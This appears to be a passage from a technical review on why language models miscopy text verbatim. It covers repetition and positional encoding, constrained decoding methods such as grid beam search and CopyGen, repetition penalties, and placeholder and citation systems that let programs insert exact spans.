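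In the first section's test with repeated blocks, leading models copied better when random changes left fewer blocks intact. If each letter changes with probability *p*, a block of *m* letters (4 to 10 in this test) stays intact with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. With four-letter blocks, changing 5% of the letters leaves 81% of the blocks intact, and changing 20% leaves 41%.

Long runs of one letter, which leading models also failed to copy in the tests by Guo and colleagues, produced some extreme failures. When asked to copy 300 *b*s, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. The test capped answers at 20,000 tokens, or 80,000 letters at four letters per token, so the model probably continued until it reached the cap. In other trials it stopped early, and 112 of its 500 answers to repetitive strings were empty, compared with none for random strings.

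### Matching the context or counting the position

A model could copy in two ways. It could work out that it has reached, say, the 57th token of the copy and fetch the 57th token of the source. Or it could look at the last few tokens it wrote, find them in the source, and write what comes next, as an induction head does.

There are 17,576 possible groups of three lowercase letters, so in a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance that a given group also occurs elsewhere is only about 6%. Matching the last three letters therefore nearly always finds the right place. In a string that repeats "abba" 250 times, every group of three occurs about 250 times. Longer groups don't help, because the string repeats every four letters. Each random change makes the letters around it distinctive, which fits the finding that messier strings were easier.

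Counting positions would solve this, but it is hard for a transformer. Most leading models use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which encode how far apart two tokens are. This makes it easy to learn a rule such as "look five tokens back". In copying, however, the right distance depends on the length of the source. If three separator tokens stand between source and copy, the next token to write is *n* + 2 places back, where *n* is the number of source tokens. The distance is 22 for a 20-token source and 502 for a 500-token source, so the model has to work out *n* first.

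Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and this type of position information cannot copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet, and that two layers are enough. Leading models have many more layers, so the problem lies in what they learn during training. The researchers suspect that these models learn a mixture of counting and matching.

Their direct evidence comes from tiny models they trained from scratch to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. In one failed copy, some attention went to the markers around the source, which a model needs for counting, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. The last layer attended to the right token but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. Models trained only on evenly random strings copied such strings perfectly but did badly on lopsided and repetitive ones. Training on lopsided strings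 fixed this for lengths the models had seen, but not for longer ones.

Fine-tuning a real language model, the open Qwen3-8B, on the copying task did not eliminate its errors either. The training strings had at most about 1,000 tokens and the test strings up to 4,095 symbols, so length rather than repetition may explain part of this failure.

### Two proposals for keeping count

Wen and colleagues propose numbering tokens in two dimensions, as in a table. Each line break starts a new row, and a token's column is its place within the row. If the copy starts on a new line, the next token to copy is always one row up, at a fixed column offset, however long the source is.

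They trained pairs of language models that differed only in their numbering, then fine-tuned them on lopsided strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of strings that the largest pair, with 1.4 billion parameters, copied exactly.

| Test strings | Numbering | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lopsided | two-dimensional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
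| Self-repeating | RoPE | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-repeating | two-dimensional | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

The RoPE model was poor at self-repeating strings of 1,000 symbols, a length it had trained on, so length was not its only problem. The new numbering did little harm elsewhere. On commonsense tests, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.8 with the new numbering and 45.9 with RoPE, while the smallest model scored one point lower with the new numbering than with RoPE.

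The method depends on line breaks. When the researchers separated source and copy with an asterisk instead of a line break, the advantage largely vanished, though a variant that learns where rows begin handled this at small scale. Quotations in running text may be harder. If a sentence starts in column 40 of an article and column 12 of a report, the model again has to work out a different offset for every quotation. Nobody has published a test of the method on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

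Guo and colleagues study the copying of runs of identical letters, where the only hard decision is when to stop, because any position in the run supplies the right letter. They prove that certain transformers cannot stop at the right point in long runs. Because computers round numbers, one more identical letter eventually no longer changes the model's calculation, so a model that writes the last letter correctly will write another. The proof covers models that ignore distance or account for it only through a penalty on attention that levels off. It doesn't cover RoPE, although the small RoPE models they trained also copied only about a quarter of such runs near the longest training length.

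Their remedy describes a position by its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Position 100 has the remainders 0, 2, 1 and 9, and the next position with the same remainders is 5,105, because 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. A two-layer model given these remainders and trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters copied at least 98% of strings between 2,000 and 5,000 letters long. Just past 5,005, its accuracy on random strings fell below 1%, which is good evidence that it used the remainders. But this model only copied letters, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would affect a general language model.

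The two studies agree that matching the recent context is not enough when the text repeats itself. They recommend different fixes, and neither group has shown that its fix works in a model that people use.

### The pull of the expected word

Repetition makes it hard for a model to find the right place in the source. Even when it finds the right place, it can write something else because the source has an unusual word where training leads the model to expect a common one.

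*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winner, "Resisting Correction", had 7,344 examples. The prompt tells the model to repeat its input and shows two sentences repeated exactly. The third sentence contains an oddity, such as a misspelling, a plural that should be a singular, or a famous quotation with one word changed. In the paper's example, the third sentence is about larger language models following "prios" over directions. With the sentence repeated up to that word, the test compares the probabilities the model gives to "prios" and "priors".

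Small models usually preferred the misspelling, which was the correct answer, and larger ones chose "priors" more often. The organisers suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about what a normal sentence looks like, which are harder to override. Training models to follow instructions made the trend stronger in the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested, even though repeating a sentence exactly is a very simple instruction.

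Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. On Resisting Correction, accuracy first fell with size and then rose again, but the largest model still did little or no better than the smallest. Adding a worked example to the prompt, with its oddity copied unchanged, put the largest model clearly ahead. Someone who needs a text copied with its mistakes could therefore try including one example of a mistake copied unchanged.

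Reasoning seems to help as well. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looks for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, but every model tested did better on Resisting Correction with more reasoning. That task only involves choosing between two given words, which is easier than copying a page, so current models may still correct their sources.

Some errors from earlier sections seem to come from the same pull. Gemini quoted a radio presenter's clipped "c'était pas" as the more correct "ce n'est pas", and a translation model replaced an Indian court's name for a statute with the standard title. In the *Pale Fire* sentence, "comments to" became the more usual "comments on" when the token heads were turned off. Plausibly, exact copying has to outweigh the model's general expectations at every token, so a weak copying signal does harm only where the two conflict. The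 scores of the right and wrong tokens are likely to be close there, and Zhang and colleagues found that copying errors concentrate where scores are close.

### From test strings to ordinary documents

The studies of attention heads used base models with about seven billion parameters, and the attention patterns behind the positional account come from models with two layers. Leading models fail on the same kinds of strings, which is consistent with the same causes, but researchers outside the companies that build these models can't examine their internals to check.

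Results on artificial strings may also not hold for real text. Zhang and colleagues tested the same three open models on both, and the table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Model | Contract clauses | Passages from articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 68 | 54 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Ministral-8B | 19 | 41 | 96 | 43 |

Ministral-8B was the worst of the three at random keys and the best at code, so a programmer who chose by random-key scores would have picked the wrong model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models that copy random letters almost flawlessly, got only 56% of the contract tasks right. In these tasks, the model also has to find the requested clause, decide where it ends, and put it into a structured format. A model can fail at any of these steps, and copying a string already marked off in the prompt tests few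 of them.

Repetition in real documents is usually less exact than in the tests. The simulated instrument readings repeated to the last digit, but noise makes each reading from a real sensor slightly different, which should make a long list easier to copy. In the document-editing test of Laban and colleagues, repetitive documents were preserved better than others. Repetition is more likely to cause copying errors in columns of zeros, timetables and configuration files, where the same characters recur with nothing distinctive between them.

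Contracts may carry a milder form of the risk. Many clauses open with the same twenty or thirty words and differ only after that. If a model relies mostly on recent context, it has several equally good matches in the source when it reaches the end of a shared opening. It could then begin copying clause 4 and continue with the end of clause 9, and both parts would match the contract word for word.

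## Decoding experiments: forcing the exact words while the model writes

Many copying errors happen when two tokens have nearly equal scores, so a small change to the scores from outside the model could correct them. In *constrained decoding*, a rule outside the model requires, forbids or favours certain tokens. The model's weights stay the same, so any difference between its output with and without the rule comes from the rule. Much of the early work was on translation for companies that wanted their own terms in the output.

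### Why an ordinary search drops the required word

A decoder that always takes the most probable token can't revise an earlier choice. In *beam search*, the decoder keeps the *k* most probable partial texts (*k* is often ten), extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the best *k* results. Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ texts of ten tokens.

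Suppose a glossary requires "relief valve" but the model favours "safety valve". The partial text "The relief" then has a low probability and may drop out of the beam before the sentence is finished. *Lexically constrained decoding* reserves places in the beam for partial texts that contain the required words, however improbable they are. In *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints*, Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues (2018) reject the alternative of using a very large beam and picking a finished translation that happens to contain the term, because the search space would be too large.

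### Grid beam search, with one two-word term

*Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) keeps a separate beam for each number of required tokens written so far. At each step, the decoder can *generate* any token the model finds probable, which leaves the count unchanged. It can also *start* a required phrase by adding its first token, or *continue* one by adding the next token, and either raises the count by one. A text in the middle of a required phrase can only continue it. Only a text that contains every required token may end.

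This invented example uses a beam of one text per count. The sentence should say that a valve sticks, and it must contain the phrase "relief valve", with each word a single token. The numbers are the probabilities of the partial texts.

| Step | No required token | One required token | Both required tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The (0.8) | relief (0.001) | |
| 2 | The safety (0.56) | The relief (0.04) | relief valve (0.0009) |
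| 3 | The safety valve (0.504) | The safety relief (0.0112) | The relief valve (0.036) |
| 4 | The safety valve sticks (0.302) | The safety valve relief (0.00005) | The relief valve sticks (0.0216) |

At step 2, the decoder starts the phrase after "The". The model gives "relief" a probability of 0.05, so "The relief" gets 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. At step 3, the decoder adds "valve", which has a probability of 0.9, and the result is far more probable than any extension of "relief valve" without an article. At step 4, the decoder keeps "The relief valve sticks" in the last column over "The safety relief valve", which has a probability of only 0.0101. The decoder then adds the end marker and returns the sentence. An ordinary search with a beam of one would have written "The safety valve sticks", which the model considers 14 times as probable.

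The decoder has no information about which source word "relief valve" translates, so it relies on the model's probabilities to put the phrase in a sensible place. Hokamp and Liu tested this on software manuals, with a glossary they had extracted automatically. Forcing the terms raised BLEU, the word-overlap score, from 26.2 to 28.0 in German and from 15.4 to 29.2 in Portuguese. Inserting the same terms at random positions in the ordinary translation gave only 25.2 in German and 18.3 in Portuguese, so most of the gain came from where the decoder placed the terms.

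### What each method costs

In grid beam search, texts that contain the same number of required words compete, even if the words differ. A finite-state version avoids this by keeping a separate beam for every subset of the required words, so three words need eight beams. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (2016) introduced the method for captioning images, and Hasler and colleagues applied it to translation.

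*Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) keeps a single beam of fixed size and, at each step, divides it among partial texts according to how many required tokens they contain. If no partial text has yet reached a given count, its places go to the neighbouring counts. To keep the search moving forward, the decoder always considers adding each missing required token to each text in the beam. It can also abandon a required phrase partway through, and the whole phrase then counts as missing again.

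The table shows how many partial texts the model must extend at each step, assuming a basic beam size of ten and one token per required word.

| Required words | No constraint | Finite-state | Grid | Dynamic allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,240 | 110 | 10 |

Dynamic allocation is slow, though its decoding time doesn't grow with the number of required words. Post and Vilar measured about 0.6 seconds per sentence, roughly three times the unconstrained time. A small beam also has little room for many required words. When four random words from the reference translation were required with a beam of five, the translations scored worse than with no required words. Four-word phrases did not have this problem, because the order of their words is fixed. This matters for protected spans, which are often single long strings.

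*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) examines a side effect of the competition inside the grid. A text that already contains a common required word is usually more probable than one that contains a rare required word, so the text with the rare word drops out and rare words end up late in the sentence. Papay and Klinger had Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, write sentences around sets of related words. The rank correlation between a word's frequency and its place in the order was −0.28, so common words tended to come first. When they added to each text's score an estimate of how improbable its missing words were, the correlation shrank to −0.06, and the decoder found more probable sentences in about the same time. Names and part numbers are rare words, so the bias should affect them most. It may be weaker in translation, where the source sentence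 suggests an order. In this test the model had no source text and didn't know which words the decoder would force.

### Right word, wrong place or ending

A decoder can output a required word in addition to the word it should replace. Hasler and colleagues give the English sentence "It already has the budget", with "Budget" as the required German word. The finite-state decoder wrote "Das Budget hat bereits den Haushalt", which means "The budget already has the budget". In another case, the term "signs" was not translated as required because the "sign" in "sign language", elsewhere in the sentence, had already satisfied the rule.

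Their remedy ties each term to its source word. The translation models of the time had attention weights that showed roughly which source word the model was translating, so the decoder inserts a term only when the weights indicate its source word, and afterwards hides that word from the model. With this change, the decoder translated the budget sentence correctly. The method also saves time, because the decoder no longer tries every required word at every step. With up to two terms per sentence, the search ran at 69% of normal speed, compared with 20% without the attention weights. However, errors in the dictionary do more damage.

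The decoder will also force a wrong word into the output. Post and Vilar translated a German sentence about a high-ranking member from Berlin and required the word "Hamburg". The output was fluent, but the member was now from Hamburg. When they required "weak", which fits nothing in the source, the decoder wrote "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin." The first error is more dangerous because a reader would not notice it. A mistake in a glossary or a list of names would go into every document in the same way.

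Languages with many word endings cause the most trouble, because the decoder inserts the term exactly as the glossary lists it. Jon, Aires and colleagues (2021) tested this in *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages*, using English–Czech sentences whose reference translation needed a different form of the term from the one in the glossary. With forcing, the right word appeared in some form 94.7% of the time, up from 81.3% without it. But it matched the reference's form only 26.0% of the time, down from 63.1%, and BLEU fell from 36.4 to 30.6. Some mismatches are still correct, because a different form can fit if the rest of the sentence differs. When they read 100 such mismatches from a different system, which they had trained to copy terms as given, 46 were wrong endings and 44 were correct translations.

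German has fewer endings, but the problem exists there too. *Training Neural Machine Translation To Apply Terminology Constraints* (Dinu, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the glossary had "humanitär" for "humanitarian". The decoder wrote "dieser humanitär" where German needs "dieser humanitären Situation", dropping both the ending and the noun. In another sentence, it placed the required noun "Festnahme" (an arrest) directly before the verb "festzunehmen" (to arrest), though the verb alone already expressed the meaning.

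Forcing also does not always produce the required words. With a beam of five, Dinu and colleagues found that translations contained the required terms from one EU glossary in only 82% of cases, compared with 76% without forcing. A beam of 20 raised this to 99% but made translation much slower.

One way to fix the endings is to have a program predict the right form from the source sentence, then force the model to use it, as *Rule-based Morphological Inflection Improves Neural Terminology Translation* (2021) does. The other is to train the model on glossary terms so that it produces the ending itself.

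### Someone has to supply the list

The best results above come from tests in which the researchers took the required words from the reference translation, so they show how the search performs with perfect information. Post and Vilar found that requiring four consecutive words from the reference raised BLEU by more than ten points, but a user who already knew those words would have little need for the translation.

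They also tried to choose the words automatically. A table of likely phrase translations did not help, and neither did a dictionary of names extracted from film subtitles, which contained too many errors. The dictionary was meant for names that differ between languages, such as the German city of Aachen, which is Aquisgrán in Spanish and Aix-la-Chapelle in French.

Lexical constraints therefore can't fix a recognition failure on their own, because something else has to identify the words to preserve. A regular expression could add an account number or e-mail address to the list of constraints, although replacing it with a placeholder is simpler. Recognising a name takes a person or a good dictionary. The hardest case is a long passage that the user describes without quoting, such as "the clause on governing law". The source contains the exact words, but the decoder has no information about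 where the passage begins and ends.

### CopyGen: when to start, how far to go, how much to accept

For this case, Zhang and colleagues developed CopyGen, which adds three small networks to the decoder. These networks read the model's internal state. The researchers train them on examples and leave the model itself unchanged.

To decide when to start copying, the decoder counts how many of the last tokens it has written also appear consecutively in the source. If there are fewer than five, it keeps generating, because a short match such as "of the" is little reason to copy. If there are five or more, the first network decides whether to copy or keep generating.

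Next, the second network proposes how many source tokens to copy, a number meant to err on the high side. On passages from scientific articles, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median number accepted was 140. If the recent words occur in several places in the source, as with contract clauses that share an opening, the decoder considers the continuation at each place.

Finally, the model checks the proposal token by token. For each token, the decoder calculates the *source margin*:

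source margin = (score of the next source token) − (highest score of any other token)

A decoder that takes the top-scoring token copies the source when the margin is positive and departs from it when the margin is negative. An error inside a span therefore has a negative margin, while an error past its end has a positive one, because the model keeps copying. As described in the first section, most correctly copied tokens have large margins, while errors have margins close to zero, so a small correction can prevent them.

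For example, one model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" in a key. If the scores were 21.3 for "IPv" and 21.4 for "Ipv" (invented numbers), the margin would be −0.1, and a correction of 0.2 would be enough to make the model write "IPv".

The third network outputs a correction between −8 and 8, which the decoder adds to the margin. The correction should be positive at a fragile token inside the span and negative just past the end. The decoder then accepts the proposal up to the first token whose corrected margin is zero or less. If the source has several candidate places, the decoder uses the one with the longest accepted stretch. If it accepts nothing, it applies the same kind of correction to the scores and writes a single token.

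A fixed correction can't separate a weak token inside the span from a tempting token just past it when both have the same margin, because it shifts both equally. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, adding 1 to every margin raised exact match on random keys from 67.2% to 71.2%, while the trained network raised it to 90.4%. Removing the correction left average accuracy at 60.5%, almost the same as the unaided model's 60.3%, so the accuracy gain comes from this third step and the proposals mainly save time. CopyGen wrote about 15 times as many tokens per second as ordinary decoding, averaged over the benchmark and three models, because it can add a long accepted stretch at once.

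### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Contracts:** extract named clauses from company filings and return them in JSON.
- **Papers:** return a passage from a scientific article, given its section and opening words.
- **Code:** briefly explain a block of Python and then quote it.
- **Random strings:** copy an invented encryption key of many lines.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B. Fine-tuning here means further training on examples of the same task. The last column shows DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest commercial model tested, without any help.

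| Task | Unaided | CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Both | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 56.0 |
| Papers | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 77.2 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 97.4 |
| Random strings | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 | 99.2 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 | 82.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact copying is a problem of control during decoding. Their results support this for random strings, where CopyGen did better than fine-tuning, but not for contracts, where CopyGen added 10 points and fine-tuning added 81. Most of the contract failures were therefore probably not copying errors. Fine-tuning also teaches the model to find the right clauses, stop at the right place and produce valid JSON. Over 90% of the gain from adding CopyGen to fine-tuned models came from the random strings.

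The wording of the request also had a large effect. With the same passages to copy, rewording the instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's unaided score on papers from 77.2% to 55.9% and raised its score on code from 80.4% to 89.5%.

Some of the expected answers are odd. In the printed example of a contract task, a stray footer code from the original filing, "201380721_5", interrupts a sentence, and the expected answer includes it. A model that left the code out, as most people would, would fail. In the example from a scientific article, the source has the citation mark "[33]" but the expected answer doesn't, so a perfect copy would have failed if the test scored against that answer. The contract example also asks for four clauses at once, and an error in any of them makes the whole answer wrong. If every task asked for four clauses and errors were independent, DeepSeek's 56% would mean that it copied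 about 87% of individual clauses correctly.

CopyGen does not change the model, but it still needs training examples. When it was trained on two of the three real-world tasks and tested on the third, its average gain for Qwen3-8B fell from 14.5 points to 7.6, and the gain on contracts disappeared. Because CopyGen reads the model's internal state, only the company that runs a closed model could add it.

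### Why simple copying rules did no better than no rule

Zhang and colleagues tested two rules that make the decoder stick to the source, on the idea that the source holds the right words. Neither rule raised the three models' average above the 51.9% they reached unaided. Allowing only continuations consistent with the source gave 51.6%. Copying the longest matching continuation, regardless of the model's predictions, gave 26.3%.

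Both rules scored zero on contracts. The first failed there because the answer has to be JSON, which puts the clauses inside quoted strings with characters that the contract doesn't contain. The second couldn't detect where a requested passage ends, and a copy that runs into the next paragraph is wrong even if it includes the right words. The second rule also scored zero on random strings and 12.4% on papers.

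Code was the exception. Both rules did better on it than CopyGen, at 89.4% and 92.9% against 82.7%. The difference comes from the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. CopyGen barely improved its score on code, from 54.2% to 55.0%, while copying the longest match raised it to 86.5%. The two larger models scored about the same with CopyGen as with the copying rule. For a small model that only has to quote blocks of code, the crude copying rule may be the better choice.

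### Settings that discourage repetition

Even without any added rule, a decoder's ordinary settings can affect copying, though randomness had little effect in this test. Zhang and colleagues sampled tokens from Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, after removing the least probable ones. The model's unaided scores on the three real-world tasks stayed within 1.5 points of its scores with no randomness. This fits the large margins of most copied tokens, since a token much more probable than the alternatives will nearly always be chosen.

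Settings against repetition are a more direct threat. Language models can fall into loops in which they write the same words again and again, and developers have several ways to discourage this. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) gives the formula for the *repetition penalty*. If a token has already appeared in the generated text, its score becomes

new score = old score / α, where α is greater than 1.

The penalty can make a model miscopy an account number. Suppose that a model reads numbers one digit at a time and has written "DE893704" of the landlord's account number. The next four digits are 0, 0, 4 and 4. The penalty applies to all of them because they have appeared before, but not to 1, 2, 5 and 6, which have not. If the correct 0 has a score of 18 and a 5 has 16, the source margin is 2, and without the penalty the decoder copies correctly. With α = 1.2, the 0's score drops to 15, the margin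 becomes −1, and the decoder writes the 5. When the correct digit scores 18, the penalty causes an error if the margin is below 3 and the rival digit has not yet appeared.

*Presence* and *frequency* penalties subtract from a token's score instead of dividing it, and the frequency penalty grows each time the token recurs. The harshest setting, *no-repeat n-gram blocking*, forbids any sequence of *n* tokens that has already occurred. If *n* is 3 and the pump's model number splits into "HX", "-", "441", "0" and "B", the model can write "HX-4410B" only once in a report. On the second mention, the decoder must write something other than "441" after the hyphen. Some software also counts the prompt as text that has already appeared, so the model can't copy three tokens in a row from the source.

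A newer method called DRY ("don't repeat yourself") has spread among programs that run open models, according to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). It penalizes spans that repeat earlier context, rather than single repeated words, and the penalty grows with the length of the span. CopyGen does nearly the opposite, encouraging further copying after a long match with the source. If a decoder applied DRY to the source text, it would penalize a quotation more with each word the model copied correctly.

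The evidence that these settings damage copying is indirect. The best of it comes from the CopyGen experiments, where a fixed correction that added 1 to the margins of copied tokens raised exact match by four points on random keys and three on code. A repetition penalty lowers those margins. The experiment did not measure how large the loss would be, which depends on the penalty, the text it counts and how many tokens have small margins. A user can measure the loss by copying the same fifty strings with the penalty on and off.

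Switching off the repetition penalty is often safe. *LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes a gentler penalty, notes that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need one, even when the decoder always picks the most likely token. Small open models still loop without one, and they are also the worst at copying.

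## System tests: letting a program do the copying

Constrained decoding still depends on the model for every character. Even CopyGen, which proposes whole stretches of the source, uses the model to check them token by token. A simpler design makes an ordinary program responsible for the exact characters. The model decides where a protected span belongs, and the program inserts the span or compares the model's version with the source. Coding agents' edit tools handle the unchanged parts of a file this way.

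A program that copies a stored string gets every character right. Most of the errors that remain in tests of these systems are ones the program can't catch: the system chose the wrong string, failed to mark it, or used it unfairly.

### Placeholders

In *placeholder translation*, a program replaces each protected span with a marker, the model translates the rest, and the program puts the spans back. This is how it could work for two sentences adapted from the pump notice.

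| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | The relief valve of the HX-4410B can jam. Owners should run `pumpctl lock --all`. |
| The program hides two spans | The relief valve of the `[PUMP_1]` can jam. Owners should run `[COMMAND_1]`. |
| The model translates | Das Sicherheitsventil der `[PUMP_1]` kann klemmen. Besitzer sollten `[COMMAND_1]` ausführen. |
| The program restores the spans | Das Sicherheitsventil der HX-4410B kann klemmen. Besitzer sollten `pumpctl lock --all` ausführen. |

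The program hides the pump's number from the model, so the model can't miscopy it. The model can still move the markers, as it did with `[COMMAND_1]` because German puts the verb last here. The program can also convert a span while restoring it, for example from 185 °F to 85 °C.

The marker's name matters because the grammar of a sentence can depend on the hidden word. As *Modeling Target-side Inflection in Placeholder Translation* (2021) explains, a single marker for everything loses the information in the original word, so later systems used markers that name a type. In the example above, German needs "der" for a pump and "des" for a motor, and a model that saw only `[X_1]` would have to guess. Type names don't prevent every error. If an English rewrite changes "the `[PUMP_1]`" to "a `[PUMP_1]`", the restored text reads "a HX-4410B", where most people would say "an". The Polish term for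 a camshaft, "wał rozrządu", becomes "wału rozrządu" in "the end of the camshaft", so pasting in the dictionary form is a mistake. The 2021 paper proposes a component that writes the hidden word in the right form, character by character. But a neural network would then be writing the characters again, so exact copying would no longer be guaranteed.

Models also lose markers, repeat them or translate them. A program can catch most of these errors by counting. The system in *Neural Machine Translation For Paraphrase Generation* (2020) discards any paraphrase whose markers differ in number or type from those in the original sentence. A summary may drop a span, so the rule for summaries has to be looser. Counting can't detect swapped markers, such as `[IBAN_1]` and `[IBAN_2]` in an invoice.

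### How often markers survive

The largest count comes from Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, who needed translated examples to train a program that finds personal information. Graehl replaced names and similar details with markers such as `[GIVEN_NAME_1]` and had Google's TranslateGemma, a translation model with 27 billion parameters, translate 69,480 texts into eight languages. A program then checked that each marker's number occurred as often as it should. TranslateGemma sometimes translated the words inside a marker. In a Turkish test, a marker for a health condition came back as `SAĞLIK_DURUMU_43`, but the program checked only the number.

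With this repair, 98.3% of the translations passed. A second model retried the 1,171 failures, leaving 164 texts (0.24%) without an acceptable translation. These rates measure only whether the markers and the structure survived, and no person checked whether each marker was in the right place.

More elaborate markers did much worse in a separate test with a smaller TranslateGemma. The model had to keep a marker, with the value itself in a second pair of brackets directly after it. Only 31 of 124 outputs kept the format, and recovering translated markers by number raised that to 50. Some outputs dropped the second pair of brackets, and others added a space before it.

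Markers that enclose words, such as web-style tags, are harder to keep than markers that replace them. D K, Biemann and Hatzel (2026), in *Just Use XML*, trained a version of the translation model NLLB to carry tags such as `<a>` and `</a>` from the source into the translation. Across about 200 languages, 92.5% of the tagged spans survived with the simplest marking and 69.3% with the most complex. Some of this loss isn't an error. Japanese often omits pronouns, for instance, so a good translation may contain nothing for the tag to enclose. This doesn't apply to account numbers, which should always appear in the translation.

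Chat models can often keep tags if the prompt asks them to. Jon and Bojar (2026), in *CzechDocs*, tested this on web pages for foreigners living in Czechia. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures word overlap, and counted the tags as part of the text. OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano scored 25.4 when asked only to translate and 87.8 when also told to transfer the markup. It scored 89.0 when the tags were stripped before translation and a program reinserted them afterward, guided by a second model that matches source words to translated words. But the reinsertion seems to have disturbed the text itself, because the score without tags fell from 55.7 to 50.4 although the model had the same input and prompt. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that language models handle simple tags inside a sentence well but struggle with more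 structured documents.

Older systems needed special training to use placeholders. In *NTT's Machine Translation Systems for WMT19 Robustness Task* (2019), placeholders improved the copying of emojis with almost no harm elsewhere when the model had trained with them from the start, but they did not work properly when added during fine-tuning.

Web authors can mark text that should not be translated with an HTML attribute, as in `<span translate="no">HX-4410B</span>`. The attribute identifies the text, but translation software still has to preserve it, either by replacing it with a placeholder during translation or by relying on the model to copy it.

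### Pointers to a passage

Placeholders require someone to identify the spans before the model starts, which isn't possible when the model's task is to find the passage that answers a question. In that case, the model can output the passage's position, and a program fetches the text. Willison traces the idea to Matt Yeung, who described it as "Deterministic Quoting" before Anthropic built it into a product.

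Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Citations*, describes the steps. A developer sends documents with a question, and the system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude writes its answer with references in a standard format, and the system converts each reference into a location and the cited text. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When asked about the colours, Claude writes that the grass is green, and the system attaches characters 0 to 20 of the document, which are the first sentence and the space after it.

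The smallest unit Claude can cite is normally a sentence, so it can't cite the first half of one and leave out the "unless" that follows. Developers can set other units by splitting the document themselves. With a PDF, the citation copies whatever text the system extracts, so a footer that lands in the middle of a sentence will appear in the citation too.

In May 2026 Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. That guarantee doesn't cover quotations that Claude writes in its own sentences, which can still be wrong, so a developer who wants exact quotations has to show readers the cited text. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that citations aren't guaranteed for every value Claude extracts, and that a prompt asking only for JSON may produce few or no citations.

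Tests of a whole system score the model and the software together, so it is often unclear how much each contributed. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) separated the two by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three setups. The model had to turn 104 vague references, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", into complete bibliography entries. In the first setup, it could only search the web. In the second, it searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and wrote the entries itself. In the third, it searched DBLP and passed on each record's key, and a program copied the entry into a file without the model seeing it. The table shows the percentage of references with each outcome, averaged over three runs.

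| Outcome | Web search | Database, model writes | Database, program writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Details missing | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong details | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

With web search, the model replaced some unfamiliar names with more common ones, changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", for example. These errors disappeared once the model had the database, even while it still wrote the entries itself. Having the program copy the entries made them more complete, because the model often left out page numbers or identifiers.

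The program did not affect which paper the model chose. About one entry in six described the wrong paper, mostly because the reference was too vague. A perfect entry for the wrong paper is harder to notice than a garbled one. In practice, the model could ask the user which paper they meant, but the test didn't allow this.

### References to fields

The same method works for single facts in a table. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write reports on basketball games from match statistics. Instead of writing a number such as 30, the models wrote the name of the field that holds it, and a program filled in the value.

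Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 reports. With both models, more than 99.5% pointed to the right field. A method that searched the finished text for values and guessed which field each came from was right less than half the time, presumably because many fields in a match table hold the same number. In a trial, human readers also took 20% less time to check a text when it had the references.

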